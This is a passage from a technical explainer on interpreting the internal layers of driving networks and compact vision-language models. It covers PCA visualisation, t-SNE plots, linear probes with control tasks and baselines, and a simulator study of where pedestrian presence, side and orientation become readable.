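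An "unlabelled" category only partly solves this problem. TransFuser++ has one, but none of its category lists includes traffic cones. A cone would probably appear as unlabelled, in the same colour as a building, even if the layer distinguished perfectly between them. The original TransFuser's top-down map had only three categories: road, lane marking and other. The TransFuser++ map has eleven, including pedestrians. Comparing the two maps can't show whether only the later network had learned to place pedestrians on the ground, because the earlier map had no colour for them.

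Labelling rules can also leave gaps in a picture. In TransFuser++, the boxes include a traffic light or a stop sign only if it applies to the ego vehicle, so the head is trained to predict no box for a red light on a side road. The top-down map also leaves out ground that the camera cannot see.

For a coarse layer, the researcher must also decide how to label a cell that contains several things. A pedestrian takes up less than one square metre of an 8 × 8 metre cell. If each cell is labelled with the category that fills most of it, no cell will be labelled "pedestrian", and the classifier will never learn to predict that category. Labelling a cell "pedestrian" whenever it contains one solves this, but then a single person causes an area of 64 square metres to be coloured red.

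Because the linear classifier cannot reshape the layer as a read-out head can, a position that it colours correctly in new scenes is stronger evidence that the layer itself separates the categories there. Some networks need no classifier, because their training forces each channel to stand for one category. Correct colours are not evidence that later layers use the distinction.

### Principal components as red, green and blue

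Principal component analysis (PCA) produces a coloured picture without labels. It treats the activations at each position as a list of numbers and finds the direction along which these lists vary most. It then finds a second and a third direction, each at right angles to the earlier ones and with the greatest remaining variation. Each position gets one number for each direction. The program rescales these numbers to run from 0 to 1 and displays them as amounts of red, green and blue.

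If *h* is the list of activations at a position, *m* the average list over all positions and *u*₁ the first direction, the amount of red before rescaling is *u*₁·(*h* − *m*). Positions with similar activations get similar colours, so a car often stands out from the road as a patch of one colour. Researchers use such pictures to inspect a layer quickly. QueryOcc is a network that predicts from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are occupied and by what. Its documentation on AlphaNeural, a site that hosts trained models, describes an option to save a PCA picture of the network's top-down features along with its top-down predictions. Seeing both together is useful because only the predictions are labelled by category.

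The colours depend on the data used to calculate them. If a researcher runs PCA separately on two frames from the same layer, cars with identical activations can be bright red in one frame and have no red in the other. This can happen because the sign of a direction is arbitrary. The directions *u*₁ and −*u*₁ capture the same amount of variation, and the program may return either. The order of the directions can also change. If the second frame has more vegetation and less open road, the direction that was first may become second, and what was red becomes green. The average *m* and the rescaling also differ between frames.

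To compare frames, the researcher has to pool the activations from all of them, calculate one average and one set of directions, and use the same scale throughout. A change of colour then reflects a change in the activations.

Comparing layers is harder. PilotNet's first two convolutional layers have different numbers of channels, so a direction in one has no counterpart in the other, and red in one layer's picture is unrelated to red in the other's. In a transformer whose layers all have the same number of activations per token, a researcher can pool the layers and fit one set of directions to all of them. But if activations are much larger in late layers than in early ones, the main direction may only separate late layers from early ones. Rescaling each layer first would help.

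Even a joint fit favours features that cover much of the image. If a feature is present in a fraction *p* of positions and shifts the activations there by an amount *d*, it contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variation. On an 8 × 8 grid, road that fills half the cells contributes 0.25*d*², while a pedestrian in one of the 64 cells contributes about 0.015*d*², a sixteenth as much. The first three directions could therefore miss pedestrians even if the layer separates them from everything else as sharply as it separates road from non-road. The program can report what share of the total variation these directions cover. If they cover 30%, a category that seems absent from the visualisation may be in the other 70%.

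A direction also need not correspond to a category. The direction of greatest variation might separate sunlit from shaded ground, or the left of the frame from the right. To claim that red means "vehicle", a researcher would still need labelled frames to check how often red positions are vehicles.

### Scatter plots of whole scenes

The methods so far colour the positions within a frame. A scatter plot instead shows each frame as one point, coloured by a label such as whether a pedestrian is present. This requires a single list of numbers per frame, which a fully connected layer provides directly. For a convolutional layer, researchers usually use pooling, which averages each channel over all positions. If a pedestrian affects only one of 64 cells, averaging divides that effect by 64, so the plot may show no sign of her even if a per-position map shows her clearly.

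The list may have hundreds of numbers, but the plot has only two or three dimensions. A common reduction method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places frames with similar activations close together. It preserves each point's nearest neighbours much better than long distances, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little. Different settings can also split one group into several or merge two. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so they will form tight clumps whatever the network has learned.

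Roosild (2022), in *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, made such a plot for a toy car and checked it numerically. The plot was coloured by speed, but the same check would apply to object category. The network steered the car using three consecutive camera frames. Roosild trained it on laps at one speed, gave it frames from laps at that speed and at another, and recorded the 256 activations of its second-to-last layer. In a three-dimensional t-SNE plot of 39,554 samples, coloured by whether the speed was familiar or unfamiliar, the two sets were clearly separated.

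The numerical check used the original 256 activations, not the plot. Roosild found three cluster centres in part of the familiar-speed data, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from other samples to their nearest centre. This measure adjusts for activations that vary together so that they don't count twice. For the network trained on fast laps, the average distance was 16.1 for new samples at the familiar speed and 100.4 for samples at the unfamiliar speed. Across this network and one trained on slow laps, the area under the ROC curve was 0.9998. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar sample is farther from its nearest centre than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect separation.

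Roosild also tried skewness, a measure of how lopsided the activations are, and found it unreliable for telling the two sets apart. A summary statistic such as skewness can stay the same even when entirely different neurons become active.

The clusters might still have reflected something other than speed, because the track was next to a large window and the light varied between recordings. Roosild therefore simulated fast driving by deleting every second frame from the slow recordings. Every image in the simulated fast set also appeared in the slow set, so the light and the laps were the same. The two sets separated just as well, with average distances of 17 and 66. This is strong evidence that the difference between frames caused the separation, but weaker evidence that the layer encodes speed as a quantity, because any sufficiently unfamiliar input might produce unusual activations.

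Frames with pedestrians may form their own cluster because they come from the same few city streets, rather than because the layer encodes pedestrians. A researcher could test this by training a classifier to detect pedestrians from the original activations and scoring it on streets not used in training, or by adding and removing pedestrians in otherwise identical simulated scenes.

### Coloured cars on the dashboard

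Many drivers know the small coloured vehicles and pedestrians on the screen of a car with driver assistance. This display resembles a top-down category map, and some descriptions of it encourage people to read it as a view of the system's thinking. InsideEVs reported that Tesla called an upgraded version of its display "mind of car" and described it as clearer to understand and more stable. These are sensible aims for a display, but a picture designed to be clear and steady may hide flicker and uncertainty in the outputs behind it.

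According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, in Tesla's owner's manual for the Model 3, the car's screen shows the roadway and "detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, curbs, bicycles, and more". The display therefore uses ready-made graphics to show a perception output, the list of things the system has recognised, rather than a layer's activations. Tesla also warns that the display may not fully represent the objects, markings, signals and other variables the system takes into account, and that the system uses camera data that may not appear on the screen.

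According to Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, Tesla's display began in software version 10.69.2 to show objects the system could not identify as a generic pile of debris, whose shape does not match the real object. Before that, a driver might have seen an empty road on the screen where the system had detected an obstacle.

Tesla also claims that the system uses some of the objects it detects, stating that the highlighted ones are priorities that the system is "actively controlling for". This may well be accurate, since the company can connect the highlight to any part of the software. But the manual does not explain how the system selects those objects, and a driver cannot remove a highlighted cyclist from the system's internal activations to see whether the car would still slow down.

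## Training a probe at every layer

A researcher can compare layers by fitting the same kind of linear model, called a linear probe, to each one and plotting how well it predicts a labelled quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, in new scenes. If the predictions are good, the quantity is decodable from that layer. A coloured picture can suggest that a layer separates cars from road, but it doesn't provide a number to compare across layers.

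Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that two groups studying language networks developed it independently. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without changing what they measure. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the input image to 31% after the last block of layers.

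Those probes predicted the categories that the network outputs, so they were likely to do somewhat better at layers closer to the output. A steering network does not output the distance to a car, so probes for distance could do best at any layer, or equally well at all of them.

### Labels and activations

The researcher first chooses a quantity and finds its true value for every frame, from a simulator or from annotated recordings. The quantity has to vary independently of others that the probe could use in its place. In ordinary footage, nearby cars look large, so a probe trained to predict distance may only detect apparent size. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, dealt with this problem by rendering simulated scenes identical except for one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was there.

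A probe's accuracy also depends on the form of the label. Suppose a layer has one activation proportional to a car's apparent height, which is proportional to 1/distance. For cars at 5, 10, 20 and 40 metres, a straight-line fit to distance explains only 71% of the variation, while a fit to 1/distance explains all of it. A researcher who tries only metres would conclude that the layer encodes distance imperfectly, even though the activation determines it exactly.

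Next, the researcher runs every frame through the network and saves each layer's activations. Frames and labels have to match in time. At 36 km/h the ego vehicle covers a metre in a tenth of a second, so a label recorded a tenth of a second late puts a parked car ahead one metre too close. The network's weights must stay fixed while the probe is fitted, because otherwise the network would be trained on the probe's task and the probe would become a read-out head.

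### Pooling, and how it can erase left and right

Many layers are too large to probe directly. PilotNet's first convolutional layer has 72,912 activations per frame, and a linear probe needs a weight for each one. A probe with more weights than frames to train on can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Alain and Bengio had the same problem with the image classifier Inception v3, whose first layers have a few million activations. They suggested using a fixed random subset of the activations, projecting them to fewer dimensions, or pooling each channel over the image.

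Pooling limits what the probe can detect. Suppose a layer has one channel that responds to pedestrians, on a grid of two rows and four columns.

| Pedestrian | Top row | Bottom row | Average of whole grid | Averages of left and right halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| On the right | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 1 | 0 and 2 |
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

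The average over the whole grid is 1 whichever side of the road the pedestrian is on. A probe can detect her from this average, but even a nonlinear one can't tell which side she is on. If the two halves are averaged separately, the left average minus the right is 2 when she is on one side and −2 when she is on the other, so a linear probe can tell the sides apart.

Theodoridis and colleagues used both versions because comparing them helps show how a layer encodes the pedestrian's side. If a probe succeeds on whole-image averages, the activations at individual positions must themselves differ between left and right. If it succeeds only on the halves, the layer has kept the pedestrian's place in the grid, but the probe can read the side only because the researcher split the grid into halves. Failure on both is stronger evidence that the side is not linearly readable than failure on the whole-image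 average alone.

Researchers usually train probes for the language-model part of a VLM on the activations of the last token, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. *Speed in the Blind Spot* does this. Such a probe misses information that is still only in the image tokens, so Theodoridis and colleagues attached an average of the image tokens to the last token's activations.

Pooling also gives the probe different numbers of inputs at different layers, from 24 per frame at PilotNet's first convolutional layer to 64 at its last. A curve could therefore rise from one layer to the next only because the probe has more inputs. Reducing each layer to the same number of principal components helps, and *Speed in the Blind Spot* uses 128. But this reduction can discard information about a distant pedestrian, as the coloured pictures could.

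### Splitting, standardising and fitting

The researcher now splits the data into frames for fitting the probe, frames for choosing its settings and frames for the final score. The split should be by scene or by town. If the researcher instead picks a random 20% of video frames for the test set, 96% of them (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) will have a nearly identical neighbour among the frames used for fitting or tuning. A probe could then score well by recognising the street and repeating the label it had there. Theodoridis and colleagues held out whole simulated towns, and *Speed in the Blind Spot* tests on 150 recorded scenes not used for fitting.

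The researcher then standardises each activation by subtracting its mean *μ* and dividing by its standard deviation *σ*, giving (*h* − *μ*)/*σ*. Both values should come from the fitting frames alone, because otherwise details of the test scenes leak into the probe.

For a category, the probe is the linear classifier used earlier for colouring positions, where softmax stands for the exponential rule that turns scores into probabilities:

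*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* holds one row of weights per category, and *b* holds one constant per category. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy, −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct category of frame *i*, and *n* is the number of frames.

For a number such as distance or speed, the usual probe is ridge regression. It predicts *ŷ* = *w*·*h* + *b* and minimises

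Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w*·*h*ᵢ − *b*)² + *α*‖*w*‖²

The first term is the squared error over the frames, and the second penalises large weights. If the activations and labels average zero, the solution is *w* = (*H*ᵀ*H* + *αI*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*y*, where *H* has one row of activations per frame and *I* is the identity matrix. With *α* = 0 this becomes ordinary least squares, the version used in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). Many activations in a layer rise and fall together. Without the penalty, least squares can give them huge weights of opposite sign, whose contributions cancel on the frames used for fitting but not on new ones.

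The penalty also makes it important to standardise the activations. With a single activation *h* and target *y*, the ridge weight is Σ*hy*/(Σ*h*² + *α*). *Speed in the Blind Spot* uses *α* = 10. With that value and 1,000 frames, an activation with a standard deviation of 1 gives Σ*h*² = 1,000, and the penalty shrinks the weight by about 1%. If the same signal has a standard deviation of 0.01, Σ*h*² is 0.1 and the penalty shrinks the weight by 99%, so the probe predicts almost the same value for every frame. A layer that carried the signal at this smaller scale would seem to have lost the quantity, even though it held the same information.

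Both fitting problems are convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a false minimum. A program that fits the classifier in small steps may still stop before it reaches the best fit, so Theodoridis and colleagues tried several step sizes and averaged ten repeats. The researcher should choose *α*, the step size and the best layer using the frames set aside for settings rather than the test frames, because with thirty layers and noisy scores, the highest test score is partly luck.

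### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of frames that the probe gets right, is misleading when one category is common. If 10 of 100 frames contain a pedestrian, always predicting "no pedestrian" gives an accuracy of 90%. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all categories with equal weight. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of a category's predictions that are correct and recall is the share of its true cases that the probe finds. Always predicting "no pedestrian" gives an F1 of 0.95 for frames without pedestrians and 0 for frames with them, so the macro-F1 is 0.47. Jeon and colleagues used F1 because their probe had to pick one of 64 grid cells, and cars occupy some cells far more often than others.

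Accuracies on tasks with different numbers of categories are not comparable either. A common correction is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the accuracy and *c* the accuracy of guessing. With five equally common categories, *c* is 0.2 and an accuracy of 80% becomes 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With two, *c* is 0.5 and the same 80% becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.60.

For numerical quantities, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |*y* − *ŷ*| and has the units of the quantity, so an MAE of 5 km/h is easy to picture. *R*² compares the probe with a constant guess at the average *ȳ*:

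*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for the constant guess, and it can be negative on new scenes. It also depends on how much the quantity varies. If a probe's squared errors average 25 (km/h)² both in mixed traffic and on a motorway, *R*² is 0.94 in the mixed traffic, where speeds have a standard deviation of 20 km/h, and 0.31 on the motorway, where the standard deviation is 6 km/h.

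Small test sets make probe accuracy noisy. With 100 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. A three-point dip between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that anything changed, although testing both layers on the same images removes some of the noise. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger than it would be with the same number of independent images.

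### Four comparisons

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which we can't tell from the number alone.

The simplest baseline is a constant guess, which should be the most common category for accuracy, the median for MAE and the mean for *R*². A probe that barely beats this baseline has extracted almost no information about the property.

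Jeon and colleagues train a probe on the raw input and subtract its score from each layer's score. The difference shows how much the layers up to that point have added to what a probe could already read easily from the input.

A probe on an untrained network with the same design shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the architecture, which can be a great deal. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) reports that probes on random networks for particle-detector data also did substantially better than a naive classifier. Random filters followed by a non-linear step produce many combinations of the input, and some weighted sum of these will often approximate the quantity being probed. *Layer-wise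 Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) refines the comparison by keeping one property of the trained weights and randomising the rest, which helps to locate the source of an improvement.

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a language model that computes a list of activations for every word in a sentence. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and recalling its label. They call the real score minus the control score "selectivity".

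| Probe and layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one. The comparison between ELMo's layers is a bigger problem for anyone who plots results against depth, because the first layer is slightly better by accuracy but the second is clearly better by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so its probe may partly rely on each word's usual label. They compare probes to "craftspeople" because the results depend on the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given.

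Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build such a control when the data are not words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this with two controls for chains of reasoning steps. The first gives each position in the chain a fixed random label, and the second shuffles the real labels among the cases at one position. A driving researcher could do the same with streets. Giving all frames from one street the same random label would test whether the probe can recognise streets, and shuffling the real labels within each street would test whether it can tell apart frames from the same street.

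Belinkov also recommends comparing the probe's score with an upper bound, such as the score of a separate network trained to predict the same quantity directly from the images. If that network scores only 85%, a probe that scores 83% is close to the best one could expect.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. A team probes three layers of a steering network for whether a pedestrian is within 20 metres, which is true in half the frames. The team splits the data by frame.

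| Accuracy (invented) | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 70% | 91% | 84% |
| Constant guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Probe on the raw input | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Probe on the untrained network | 66% | 68% | 64% |
| Random label per street | 64% | 88% | 55% |
| Probe on the trained network, new streets | 62% | 67% | 82% |

Layer 5 has the highest score and comfortably beats the constant guess, the raw input and the untrained network. But it fails the random-label check, because the same kind of probe reaches 88% on random labels. Streets are easy to identify from layer 5, and most frames from a street have the same answer, so a probe can score well by identifying the street. When the team splits the data by street and refits the probe, the score falls to 67% at layer 5 but only to 82% at layer 8, so the apparent peak at layer 5 came from the original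 split.

The random labels showed that the 91% score was poor evidence that layer 5 encodes pedestrians, but they did not prove that it fails to encode them. Splitting the data by street gave better evidence. With that split, the random-label control is no longer useful, because a probe can't guess a street's random label from other streets, so every layer will score about 50%.

### Linear probes against stronger ones

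A small neural network used as a probe usually scores higher than a linear one, but researchers disagree about whether to prefer it. Some favour linear probes because they can do little computation of their own. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a probe that can approximate any function may succeed because of its own power, whatever the layer contains. For example, a strong probe on an early layer could find a car's outline, measure its height and convert this into a distance in metres. The researcher would then credit the layer with a calculation that the probe had done.

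Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which the activations *h* reduce uncertainty about the label *z*:

*I*(*z*; *h*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *h*) ≥ *H*(*z*) − *H*_q(*z* | *h*)

*H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about *z* before seeing the activations *h*, *H*(*z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and *H*_q is the cross-entropy of a particular probe. A probe's expected cross-entropy can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so *H*(*z*) − *H*_q is a lower bound on the information the layer holds about *z*. If half the frames contain a pedestrian, *H*(*z*) is one bit. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits shows that the layer holds at least 0.6 bits about whether a pedestrian is present,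 and a stronger probe with 0.25 bits raises that bound to 0.75. On this view, a better probe gives a better estimate, and learning the task is the same as finding the information.

The definition is sound, but it doesn't suit a comparison of layers. Since layers cannot add information, a perfect probe would never do better on a later layer than on an earlier one. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and call for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract. They also propose measuring a gain, which is the information in the full activations minus the information left after a function has reduced them. When they used a function that kept only the identity of each word, the full activations of the language model BERT gave more information about parts of speech than word identity alone in only five of eleven languages. For driving, one could measure how much better a probe predicts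 distance from a whole layer than from the apparent size decoded from that layer.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between a strong probe, which estimates whether information is present at all, and a linear probe, which tests whether it is linearly decodable. The linear probe is more useful for following a network's progress from pixels towards a plan, because it can detect how the layers transform the information. But it can fail even when the information is present, so it is better to run both probes. If the strong probe performs much better, this suggests that the layer encodes the quantity non-linearly.

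Other methods help separate what a layer encodes from what a stronger probe learns itself. Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular remedy, randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably help. Belinkov describes a method by Voita and Titov that measures how compactly the labels can be encoded for a receiver that already has the activations, so a probe that needs a complicated rule scores worse than one with a simple rule.

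*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a probe does the addition itself. Its probes could read the numbers to be added almost perfectly at layer 5, but could predict the correct answer well only in deeper layers. A probe that did the addition itself should have predicted the answer well at layer 5 too. The same test would work for time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. If a strong probe finds the gap and the closing speed in layer 3 but the time to collision only in layer 7, the probe is probably not doing the division.

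Random labels are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control depends on the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. But in Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe scored 71.2 on one layer and 65.2 on the other, so the layer also affects the score.

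*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a linear probe can score well on two very different kinds of layer. In one, the probed quantity accounts for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, the layer is a rich non-linear mixture of the input, from which a linear rule can extract almost any smooth quantity. The paper recommends checking whether the quantity can predict the activations, whether it lies along their main directions of variation, and whether the probe still works under different conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes probes that lost most of their accuracy on negated versions of the statements they were fitted to, with some falling below chance. A pedestrian probe fitted in dry daylight should also be tested at dusk in the rain.

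### When the curve falls in late layers

Probe performance often rises through the middle layers of a network and falls near the end. The late layers may discard the quantity, or they may only store it in a form that is harder for the probe to decode.

Let *s* be 1 if a pedestrian is on the left and −1 if on the right, and let *t* be 1 if the car is about to turn left and −1 if it is about to turn right. Suppose a middle layer has the activations *s* and *t*, and a later layer has *s* × *t* and *t*.

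| Pedestrian | Turn | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Left | Right | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Right | Left | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Right | Right | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

In the middle layer, a linear probe identifies the pedestrian's side from the first activation and is always right. In the later layer, no linear rule gets more than three of the four cases right, and if the cases are equally common, the fitted classifier has weights of zero and performs at chance. The side can still be recovered by multiplying the later layer's two activations, which gives *s*. The later layer stores whether the pedestrian is on the side the car will turn towards, which is more useful for planning than left or right.

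Theodoridis and colleagues argue that information stored non-linearly can no longer affect the output at the end of a VLM, because only a linear step separates the last activations from the chosen word. This holds when the word names the probed quantity, as "left" does, but not for a planner, which could brake based on *s* × *t* while a probe for *s* stays at chance.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) found that its image encoder's best features for many tasks were in intermediate layers, and that further training could make them available at the output. As the final layers specialise in the output the network is trained to produce, other quantities become harder to read.

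Sometimes a later layer has lost information rather than changed its format. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used a probe with two hidden layers to repeat its tests of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. On the last layer, this stronger probe raised the score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086, but it scored 0.214 on an early layer. If the relation had only changed format, the probe should have recovered much more of it from the last layer. The paper concludes that the relation is missing from the summary token at the end of the text.

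The results in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) are harder to interpret. Non-linear probes scored higher than linear ones overall, but for one model both scores rose until about layer 20 and then fell. The later layers may have lost the information, moved it to tokens that the probes did not cover, or encoded it in a format too complicated for either probe to read. Probing the other tokens would test the second possibility. A stronger probe could test the third, but if it also failed, that would rule out only the formats it can read.

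## Object presence, position, size and distance across the layers

Theodoridis and colleagues used their matched scenes, rendered in the CARLA simulator, to study four concepts. For presence, they added or removed a pedestrian or a traffic barrel. For count, they showed between zero and four pedestrians or barrels. For side, they lit the left or right indicator of a truck ahead, or placed a pedestrian on the left or right of the road. For orientation, they showed a pedestrian or a bicycle facing left or right. The objects were 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres from the camera, except that the roadside pedestrian was out of view at 5 metres. They rendered 500 images per class at each distance. They fitted the probes on 400 of these, chose settings on 50 and tested on 50 from a town they had not used for fitting.

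All six VLMs had fewer than four billion parameters, because computers in cars cannot run much larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models, and two versions of VST had extra training in spatial reasoning. Only DriveFusionQA was tuned for driving.

### Where each concept becomes readable

The table gives accuracies corrected for guessing, so 0% is chance level. "Halves" means the probe received separate averages for the left and right halves of the image.

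| What differs | Vision encoder | Language model | At long range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or barrel present | Near perfect by the middle-to-late layers at 5–20 m | Stays high | Lower at 30–50 m, with some recovery in the middle language layers |
| Number of pedestrians or barrels | Rises quickly but stays imperfect | Jumps in the middle layers | Lower |
| Truck's lit indicator | Near 0% from whole-image averages; 85% (Ovis2.5) and 73% (Qwen3-VL) from halves at 5 m | Jumps from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers at short range | Poor from 20 m |
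| Pedestrian's side of the road | Up to 76% from whole-image averages (Ovis2.5); near perfect from halves at short range | Jumps in the middle layers | Still jumps in the middle layers |
| Pedestrian's orientation | Low; partly readable from halves at 5 m | Low | Low |
| Bicycle's orientation | Readable from halves at short range, best in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL | No comparable jump | Near 0% from 20 m |

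A pedestrian's presence is readable from the vision encoder, even though the encoder does not receive the question and so has no cue to look for one. Probes on the encoder could read the side of the truck's indicator only from the image halves. In the middle layers of the language model, which does receive the question, the indicator's side also becomes readable from whole-image averages. InternVL3.5 shows this jump too but answered the indicator question no better than chance, so the jump is not simply the model forming its answer.

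In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, the probes for counting did slightly worse at the projector than just before it, then recovered in the language model. For Ovis2.5 at 10 metres, accuracy on the number of pedestrians rose from 67.6% at language layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16. Everything these language models receive about the image passes through the projector, so its output must still have contained the information in a form that averaging or a linear rule missed.

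DriveFusionQA broadly followed the same patterns as the other models. This suggests that tuning a model for driving need not change what can be read from its layers, although one model is little evidence about driving VLMs in general.

Each two-way comparison had only 100 test images, so Theodoridis and colleagues recalculated the results using the lower end of each 95% confidence interval. The main patterns remained with these lower values, which for whole-image averages were on average about eight points below the measured accuracy.

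### Presence at a distance is not distance

A pedestrian's presence was harder to read at 30 to 50 metres than at 5 to 20. This gap first appeared in the vision encoder, and the language model partly reduced it. For Ovis2.5 at 50 metres, the corrected accuracy rose by 32% between the first and last language layers. At long range, the presence of barrels was harder to read than that of pedestrians, perhaps because barrels are smaller or were less common in the training data.

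These results don't show that a layer encodes distance. The team trained a separate probe at each distance, and only to detect whether the pedestrian was present. Suppose an activation is 1 when the network detects a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and the network detects every pedestrian at 5 metres but only half of those at 50. Presence would be harder to decode at 50 metres, but an activation of 1 would be the same for a near pedestrian as for a distant one. To test for distance, a researcher would have to pool the images from all six distances and train a probe to predict the distance in metres.

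Averaging may also exaggerate the fall in accuracy with distance, because a pedestrian at 50 metres covers only about a hundredth of the image area covered at 5 metres. Probing the individual positions the pedestrian occupies would separate this effect from a real weakness in the encoder. Averaging cannot explain the whole fall, though, because the probes on the language model also received the last token without averaging, and long-range accuracy was still lower there.

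### Checking the probes' directions

A probe's weights define a direction in the layer's activations. The team compared these directions across kinds of scene and found that the pedestrian-presence direction resembled the barrel-presence direction more than it resembled the directions for other concepts. The same held for count and side. The resemblance was weak for orientation, where the probes had mostly failed, and for presence and side in InternVL3.5.

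The probes for pedestrian presence were also tested on real photographs from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Probes fitted only to simulated scenes were right on 81.5% to 97.6% of 168 images, depending on the model. Those for counting were right on 61.5% to 90.4% of 52 images. All the pedestrians were about 5 metres away, so these results don't show whether the probes would work on real pedestrians at 30 metres.

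In the most informative check, the team asked each model to describe an image, then asked again while adding the probe's direction to the activations of one language layer or subtracting it from them. When they subtracted the "pedestrian" direction in Ovis2.5, the model described the road, barn and cornfields but mentioned no person. They counted an intervention as successful if the description changed as intended and otherwise stayed accurate.

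Across the six models, 94% to 100% of valid trials succeeded for pedestrian presence and 88% to 100% for the pedestrian's side of the road. Changing one barrel into two succeeded less often, in 43% to 71% of trials in the five models not tuned for driving. Intervening changed DriveFusionQA's pedestrian count in only 3 of 38 trials, although the count could be decoded from its layers. A quantity can therefore be decodable even when its direction has little effect on the output, though the team did not search thoroughly for the best place to intervene.

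These rates are somewhat inflated, because the team tried five strengths per image, counted a success if any one of them worked, and used only the closest objects. In the tests of side, they also altered the last token at late layers, where the direction might simply make the word "right" more likely than "left". Adding random directions of the same length would show how often a description changes for unrelated reasons. The output was always text, so these trials don't show that the direction would affect a steering command or a planned path.

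### "Perceptual" and "cognitive" failure

Theodoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer a perceptual failure when a linear probe cannot read the relevant information from the model's last layer, and a cognitive failure when the probe can read it but the model still answers wrongly. To compare like with like, they fitted new probes to the last token alone, the same activations from which the model chooses its answer. These are some of the results at the shortest distance:

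| Question | Model | Model's answers correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which indicator is on? | Ovis2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Which indicator is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Which side is the pedestrian on? | DriveFusionQA | 63% | 99.0% |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | VST, after reinforcement learning | 38% | 87.0% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Qwen3-VL | 45% | 60.5% |

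The last row shows a perceptual failure, and the three rows above it show cognitive ones. This distinction is useful to developers because improving the vision encoder would probably not help InternVL3.5 with indicators.

The labels can mislead, however. The team concludes that the language model, rather than the vision encoder, is the main bottleneck for orientation at short range, even though "perceptual" suggests a fault in the encoder. A "cognitive" failure may come from vocabulary instead of faulty reasoning. These models choose from about 150,000 tokens, and several near-synonyms of the right answer can split its probability, so a wrong word scores highest. A classifier that the team fitted to the scores of a few tokens nearly closed the gap in some cases by using words such as "none" and "neither" alongside "no". In others, including InternVL3.5's answers about indicators, the classifier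 helped little or relied on unrelated words.

The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from hundreds of labelled examples which direction means "left". The model had to answer without any.

### Pixel height, real height and distance

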